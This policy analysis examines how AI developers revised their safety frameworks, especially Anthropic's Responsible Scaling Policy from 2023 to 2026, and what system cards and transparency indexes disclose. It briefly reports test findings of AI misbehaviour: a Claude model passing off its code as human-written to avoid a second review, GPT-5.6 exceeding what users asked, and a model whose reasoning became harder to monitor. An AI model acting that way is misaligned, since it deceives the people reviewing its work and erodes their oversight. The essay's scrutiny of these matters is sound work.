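The Frontier Model Forum defends the flexibility. It argues that fixed limits "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards", and that companies may be unable to keep to them without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum speaks for companies that benefit from these clauses, but the argument has some merit. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous help, a careful company that holds back an equivalent one loses customers and prevents little harm.

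The Forum also concedes the main objection. It warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a small risk and the total becomes large, and says that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. As one remedy, it suggests that companies promise standards at least as strict as current industry practice and share information about their safeguards. This would keep any one company from falling behind its peers, but standards could still decline across the whole industry.

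Companies can measure at least some risks against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by rivals don't make the same ability look less dangerous. The competitor clause applies afterwards, when OpenAI decides which safeguards the ability requires. In Short and Toffel's study, American plants kept their promises more often when regulators also watched their competitors, which suggests that such oversight could help protect careful AI companies too.

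Vaguer text may also reflect learning, since developers had little experience when they wrote the early frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept this and add that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public document. But they object that when a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is retreating from its commitments. Anthropic gave up more in its 2026 revision than was lost in either of these revisions, including its promise to pause unilaterally, but the company explained the changes publicly and at length.

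We would expect a company that learns a test is bad to adopt a better one. The early triggers in Google DeepMind's version 3.1 fit that pattern. The missing "2x" is harder to defend, because OpenAI's framework still had a comparable number: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. xAI did not publish a better limit to replace its honesty limit, though it could fairly have said that the original was poorly chosen. Stein-Perlman had argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

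In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies, argues that companies that write their own rules will end up with the weakest ones. The revisions only partly support this, since even xAI's framework became stricter in places. The December 2025 version adopted SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The June 2026 version added the risk of large-scale manipulation, a full risk assessment at least once a year, and protection against state-sponsored thieves. It also says that xAI "will" send incident reports to the authorities, though only when the law requires it. Several of these additions come directly from a statute or the EU's code, and xAI has dropped the two numerical limits it had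 chosen for itself.

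## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the twelve frameworks and the easiest to follow over time. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, along with a log of the changes and usually a reason for them. Readers can use this record to examine whether a developer that loosens its rules has learned something or is backing out of a promise, a question that xAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions left open. When Anthropic loosened its rules, it often seems to have both learned something and backed out of a promise.

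### The 2023 rule

The first version had the if-then design that most frameworks now share. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the protections for the next level weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

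The rule required Anthropic to pause only if its safety work fell behind, and it was partly meant to keep that work on pace. Teams that wanted to release a stronger model had a reason to help the safety teams finish. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes.

The early text also required Anthropic to repeat its full set of tests at least every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in computing power, so that Anthropic would have warning well before a model reached the level at which it might become dangerous.

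Anthropic could loosen the rules because of competitors only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Rules that changed shortly before they would bind

Version 2.0 came in October 2024. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe.

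Anthropic then changed the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the buffer with a general duty to estimate how further progress would affect the results. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody yet knew how to measure a buffer reliably. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic volunteered that it had been three days late, which few companies do. But a general duty is harder for outsiders to check than a deadline or a multiple.

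Version 2.0 also widened the exception for competitors. The earlier text would have allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards only in something close to a world emergency. Under the new version, Anthropic might lower them if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

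Anthropic made two further changes in spring 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22. That model was the first to get the third level of protections.

- On March 31, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. The same update did add new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research.
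- On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level. The standard had already excluded employees working for a highly sophisticated state. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic said it made the May change because the main danger was large numbers of people getting dangerous help with weapons. It considered this more likely to happen through a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That comparison is reasonable, but one stolen copy posted online would also reach large numbers of people. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. It may have been minor, but it narrowed the standard a week before Anthropic had to meet it, which will make it hard to convince outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

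### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
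| Pausing | Firm: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Firm in only two situations, which depend on rivals |
| Keeping the risk from far more capable models low | Firm, apart from the competitor exception | A recommendation to the industry |
| Protections already in use against weapons misuse | Firm | Still firm: Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Security against the best-resourced thieves | Part of the safeguards for higher levels | A recommendation, with research projects as the company's own plan |
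| Overall risk | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Added: a risk report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | No published roadmap | Added: a roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| A rival's better safeguard | No general duty to match it | Added: a "significant effort" to match it if the cost is similar, but no duty to delay |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

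Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, and that is probably the case that matters most. Anthropic previously had to identify a careless rival before it could lower its safeguards, but under the new text it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell, and in those cases the new text doesn't require it to delay.

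The rewritten policy makes this reasoning somewhat harder to use. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by citing the risk from other companies' models, its risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. OpenAI's competitor clause also requires a public announcement, but Anthropic's procedure requires much more explanation.

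### The argument that a lone pause helps nobody

Anthropic's official reason for rewriting the policy is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a company that stops alone removes only its own share of the risk. Its customers and researchers may move to less careful companies. In Anthropic's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

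I think this argument is right about some cases and doesn't do enough to justify the rewrite.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. The exception in version 2.0 also already covered that situation by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a careless rival caught up. A company worried only about that case could have kept the promise to pause and used the exception if it arose.

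### Why a strict rule can bias the judge

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave another reason in a personal capacity: hard thresholds had created pressure to declare that dangerous abilities were absent. This argument matters more for studying self-reporting because it applies to any strict rule that a company enforces on itself.

Suppose a model's test results are ambiguous, and an honest tester would put the chance that it has a dangerous ability at 50%. The company must pause for six months and lose $500 million if it declares the ability present (both numbers are invented), but it can continue if it declares the ability absent. In the misreporting condition, the gain *g* is the cost the company avoids by not pausing, so a stricter rule makes *g* larger. The chance of detection *p* stays small, because an honest tester could also have concluded that the ability was absent.

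A developer's assessment of its own compliance can be distorted without anyone lying. Testers decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities, which experts to believe and when they have enough evidence. If they lean slightly towards the convenient answer each time, the final declaration can be badly wrong even though every step looks defensible. American companies with weak accounting controls faced a similar temptation, and most of those that later had to correct their accounts had reported that their controls were effective.

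Anthropic's own record supports Karnofsky. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The current threshold applies when AI progress has sped up by a factor of 2, and six months later Anthropic estimated that the speedup was below that. METR calculated that the unpublished figures implied 1.97. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet a strict rule would have made a great deal depend on the difference.

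Anthropic had other ways to relieve the pressure. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It had also given Claude Opus 4 stronger protections without first establishing that the model needed them. In both cases the company took the precaution without settling whether it was required. That works when the precaution is manageable, but a pause is far more burdensome than a report, so Karnofsky's argument is strongest for the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped.

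Another solution is for outside bodies to decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Anthropic writes that this would be ideal, but no outside body had that power over the company in February 2026. Anthropic therefore kept making the decision itself and made the consequence less strict.

Critics see a different danger in withdrawing a promise to pause, which is useful to rivals and governments because the company might one day have to give something up to keep it. If the company withdraws the promise as that day approaches, others will discount its remaining promises and feel less need to keep their own. The changes of spring 2025 strengthen this criticism, because they followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments, although readers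 easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

Both sides can be right, because the promise may have been biasing Anthropic's judgement and dropping it may still have made other companies' promises less credible.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Most changes concerned who checks the company's work and what counts as crossing a threshold.

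Version 3.2, from April 29, made the policy stricter by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July 8, added one requirement and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed material from a public report, but it only has to show the complete version to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change also means fewer people could notice if the public version is misleading.

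In version 3.3, from May 26, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. Now the AI has to be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. That is probably harder to meet, but the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

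Anthropic had the most trouble defining when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research:

| Version | When Anthropic counts the threshold as met |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI |
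| 3.4 (July) | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best extended run Anthropic has seen without such help |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A company progressing at double that rate would improve 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

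The July change matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose that without AI's help the improvement would have fallen to threefold a year, and that AI keeps it at ninefold (again, invented numbers). A ninefold improvement is two years of the slower progress in one, so it could have met the April definition. It doesn't meet the July definition, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason for the change is that the threshold should detect progress that makes further progress faster, and in this example the pace is steady.

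Anthropic again made a threshold harder to reach when it was close to reaching it. But four months later it declared that it had reached the stricter threshold, which is evidence against the suspicion that it had changed the definition to avoid making such a declaration.

### The declaration of November 2026

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions of its filing:

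1. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
2. On November 2, it added that it had already failed to identify one in time. That version also warned that it might imminently meet the threshold.
3. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

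The day before that last filing, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. There is a good reason for this, since by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind that progress is already finished. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't state which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

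The declaration puts several of the company's plans into effect. Anthropic is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

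The declaration doesn't seem to require a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead. There also isn't strong evidence that every close competitor can show its models are safe. Under the current version, Anthropic needs to log, test and report, whereas version 2.2 would have required adequate safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that could cause a catastrophe.

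This fits Karnofsky's argument, which implies that a company admits to crossing a line more readily when the admission has milder consequences. But the episode isn't a clean test, because Anthropic had other reasons to be candid. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so Anthropic may have been more worried about securities law than about its own policy. METR had also published its own assessment of the acceleration five days earlier.

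### A voluntary delay

On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to a passage reposted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted better protection against model theft and more confidence in how the model would behave. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

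This looks much like the original rule, under which safeguards had to be ready before training continued. But here Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay itself, after the fact, and doing nothing would not have broken a promise. In version 3.1, it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

The delay also weakens the claim that a company can't afford to stop alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. By contrast, credible climate targets had lowered companies' share prices. One morning's trading proves little, especially as rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend, and a six-week delay costs much less than an open-ended pause. But Anthropic did slow down on its own, weeks after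 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the October filing that it would not.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the complaint was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

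The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably didn't all object to the same thing. The central charge has some support in Anthropic's own documents. Mowshowitz read the October filing as describing a business plan built on using AI to improve AI, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed.

Nolan points out that Amodei's essay of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), responded to some of these concerns. Amodei called for legislation that would limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. He suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than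 100 others. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland and Anthropic both think that one company can't make AI safe alone, but they disagree about how much a company should give up before the others agree.

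### Whether other companies followed

Other developers clearly copied the basic idea of the policy. GovAI, which gave version 3.0 a mixed review, notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

It is harder to show that anyone copied the weakening. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. OpenAI may have imitated Anthropic, but both companies faced the same competition and could have adopted the clause independently. Since the February 2026 rewrite, xAI has dropped its numerical limits and Google DeepMind has tightened its framework, but neither change resembles Anthropic's division between company plans and industry recommendations.

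The evidence that other developers copied Anthropic's risk reports is also weak. The law explains xAI's new yearly risk assessment and the summaries that large developers send to California more simply than Anthropic's example does.

Amodei believes that good practices spread through recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of something responsible that Anthropic does, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested". Amodei is not a neutral source, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. But the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes so hard for researchers. If Amodei is right, the February rewrite gave rivals one less reason to promise to pause, because candidates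 can no longer cite Anthropic's old promise as a reason for choosing it.

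## What companies publish in system cards when they release a model

A system card reports what a company found when it tested a particular model, so it gives outsiders their best chance of checking whether the company kept the promises in its safety framework. Publishing a card with each major model has become a firm norm among the leading American developers. It is less clear which releases count as major, and whether a card's contents have much influence on the decision to release.

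### What a 2026 card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, is 319 pages long. The two are versions of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

| Part of the card | Pages | Main subjects |
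|---|---|---|
| Scaling-policy evaluations | 42 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, overall risk from misaligned behaviour |
| Cyber | 12 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, suicide and self-harm, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 11 | Malicious use of the model as an agent, attacks on the agent itself |
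| Alignment | 119 | Deception, reckless actions, whether the model can tell that it is in a test |
| Model welfare | 34 | The model's apparent preferences and reactions to its circumstances |
| Capabilities | 56 | Benchmarks in coding, science, office work and other fields |
| Introduction, contents and appendix | 27 | |

The company writes the card, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results, but outsiders supply some of the evidence. METR tested how well the model could do AI research, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its cyber abilities and safeguards. The alignment chapter also has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", which gave the model a chance to comment.

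Companies can revise a card after publishing it, and Anthropic corrected this one twice in June. For the first sixteen days, the executive summary described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", although Anthropic had concluded in the body of the card that it was "very low". The error made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic believed, so it was hardly self-serving. But it concerned one of the card's main conclusions, and many readers of a 319-page document will read only the summary.

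### Missing and late cards

In early 2025 even leading developers published some system cards late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, in late March without one. In early April Google DeepMind said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the card was still missing, in apparent violation of promises Google had made to governments. Google published the card in mid-April. OpenAI also published its card for deep research weeks after releasing the tool.

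OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The argument is partly reasonable, because OpenAI had other models that were stronger in important ways, and the 2023 White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. But "frontier" has no agreed definition, so a company that can exempt a model by saying it isn't frontier has considerable control over when it has to report.

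The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model spends longer reasoning, was about the same kind of boundary. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so Gallagher and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. Google gave two answers:

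1. Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the evaluations of that model applied.
2. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is consistent with Gallagher's suspicion but does not prove it.

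Google's first answer is weak even if it is true, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whatever the underlying model. Its second answer is better, because the wording Gallagher quotes requires an evaluation but doesn't obviously require Google to publish it at once. Google may therefore have kept its promise, but outsiders had only a spokesperson's word for it. Google had also set a different precedent by publishing a separate card for the earlier version of the mode, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

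| Release | What the company published | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, February 2025 | System card | Weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card | About three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Model card | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | No separate card at launch | Gemini 3.1 Pro's card followed after seven days |
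| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | System card | Same day |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | One card for a limited preview, another dated July 9 | With each stage |

The table covers disputed and prominent cases, so it can't give an average delay, but it suggests that cards for headline models now come out on time. Smaller releases now get cards too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for its cheaper Flash models, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has separate cards for image and voice models and addenda for minor updates. OpenAI declined to write a card for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but by autumn 2026 it was writing them for much smaller changes.

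Part of the reason is probably a California law that, since January 2026, has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The leading companies had mostly begun publishing on time before then, as Gemini 3 Pro's card illustrates, but the law makes it much harder for them to stop.

### Why page counts mislead

A comparison that circulated on social media in July 2026 gave page counts of 319 for Claude Fable 5's card, 77 for GPT-5.6's and 26 for Gemini 3's. The first figure fits the card's table of contents, whose last entry is on page 316, and matches the total given by Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The second is too low for the July 9 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), whose last section starts on page 79, and may come from the preview card. The Gemini 3 figure is the hardest to use because Google spreads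 its reporting over several documents.

Page counts would be misleading even if they were accurate. The chapter on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework, takes up about 48 pages of the GPT-5.6 card. Anthropic's scaling-policy and cyber chapters together take up 54. The two cards therefore have about the same number of pages on the dangers that the frameworks are mainly supposed to control, although Anthropic's card is four times as long. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic's chapters on alignment, model welfare and benchmarks. The alignment chapter is valuable, but the 56 pages of capability scores aren't needed to judge whether a model is safe to release.

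A short card may also rely on a longer one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk judgement partly on the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. OpenAI similarly reused the safeguards from the main GPT-5.6 card for an update in August. This avoids repetition, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the models that depend on it. Anthropic had judged the alignment risk of Fable 5 to be very low, but its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites "increased uncertainty" after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

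A company that publishes a short model card is not necessarily disclosing less than it used to. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes itself as containing more essential information than the company's previous cards.

### Following one claim from test to conclusion

To check a risk claim, a reader needs to know what the company tested, what result it would have found unacceptable, and why the actual result justified the conclusion. A reader can easily follow most of the reasoning behind one claim in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship, would produce more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 but would still meet the company's safety bar.

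Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removing the final reply from each and having the new model write its own. Software then labelled the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. The forecast violation rate for sexual content was 0.07%, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5 under the same procedure. That is a relative increase of 40%, or 20 more violations per 100,000 replies.

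OpenAI describes the method well. It explains which conversations it excluded, and reports that simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed by a factor of about 1.2. But the conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. OpenAI also couldn't check the forecasts in its previous card against what later happened, because it had since changed the method too much. It promised to make such checks possible in future.

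The increase could be partly chance. OpenAI flagged any change that luck alone would produce less than 10% of the time, and it made no correction for testing several kinds of content at once. Suppose there were ten independent categories (an invented number) and nothing had really changed in any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A loose test like this is the cautious choice for a safety report, because it makes the company more likely to report a problem.

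OpenAI writes that the absolute rate "remains low" and that the model "meets our safety bar in this area", but it doesn't specify that bar in the passage. A 40% increase passed, so OpenAI can't be requiring each model to do at least as well as the last. Readers can't tell whether 0.1% would have failed, or whether OpenAI set a number before seeing the result. They also have to take on trust its conclusion that the increase doesn't materially change the overall risk. That conclusion is probably right, because the forecast covers the model on its own and other safeguards should stop some of the bad replies.

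Claims about catastrophic risks can be difficult to check for a different reason, which is that test scores may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's published threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is roughly that a model could replace one of the world's leading specialists, and the Fable 5 card concludes that the model hasn't crossed it. The card's automated tests for this threshold include designing RNA sequences and predicting how altered virus shells will behave. These tests are informative, but it isn't obvious what score would show that a model could replace such a specialist. Anthropic acknowledges that the judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

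Anthropic rewrote the threshold only two weeks before the card came out, which makes this harder to assess. Anthropic writes in the card's summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The old threshold covered significant help to a moderately resourced team, so the model wouldn't necessarily have met it, and Fable 5 has safeguards meant to block such help. But the summary's wording is close enough to the old threshold that a reader would want Anthropic to apply both definitions and publish both results.

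### What the two indexes measure

Two organisations regularly score how much AI companies disclose, and the latest results from both suggest a decline. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their flagship models, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. The thirteen companies fell into three clusters, averaging around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford Report, 2025).

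The averages aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. The new ones cover how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. The index also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These newcomers can't easily account for the whole drop. Even if all three had scored only 15, the other ten companies would have averaged

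(13 × 40 − 3 × 15) ÷ 10 = 47.5

which is still well below 58. The new indicators could account for much of the rest, though Meta's fall from 60 to 31 was considerably larger than the drop in the average.

Companies that stay out of the index probably get lower scores for the same conduct. In 2024, taking part led companies to reveal new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For the 2025 index, seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

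Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked IBM first in 2025 and found that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. The index gives a good deal of weight to what companies disclose about how they build their models, so a developer could publish an excellent system card on weapons risks and still score badly for keeping its training data secret.

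The other index pays more attention to safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies, using a survey of the companies as part of the evidence. The July 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has 37 indicators in six areas. Two of those areas bear most directly on system cards:

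| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- |

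Eight of the nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for assessing risk, and Meta got the same grade for both. Grades in different areas depend on different indicators, so the comparison is rough. Still, the experts seem to think companies are better at publishing what they know than at finding out what they need to know. Only three companies in the table got better than a D+ for sharing information, so the norm is far from covering the whole industry.

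Four companies' overall grades fell between the two editions and one rose, but this is weak evidence about system cards in particular. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause, so some of the decline may reflect weaker promises rather than worse reporting. The grades also depend on judgement, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

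### Reporting tests and acting on them

For years, companies published this information voluntarily. No law required a safety report at release, and a developer could have launched each model with only a page of benchmark scores and a promise that it took safety seriously.

The cards also contain unflattering admissions. Anthropic gives an example of Claude trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. It also acknowledges that the new model was in some respects worse than its predecessor at responding to users who discussed suicide. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The better system cards are remarkably frank compared with what American companies admitted about their weak accounting controls, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them as public relations.

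This frankness gives critics evidence they would otherwise lack. In the introduction to its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards" for a model with high cyber capability. On page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet its framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics read the same text and found no ambiguity.

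A company can report hundreds of tests without showing that any of them could have stopped the release. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This is a cautious judgment, but the card presents it much like a technical detail.

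In Martino Lena's second and more important example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. It treated the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard and promised not to accept any further loss of monitorability. That may have been the right decision, but if a company can respond to a worse result by relying on a different safeguard, the test doesn't determine whether the model is released, and the promise holds only if the company chooses to keep it. Martino Lena wants the EU to maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, so that companies would have to explain each judgement and outsiders could compare them.

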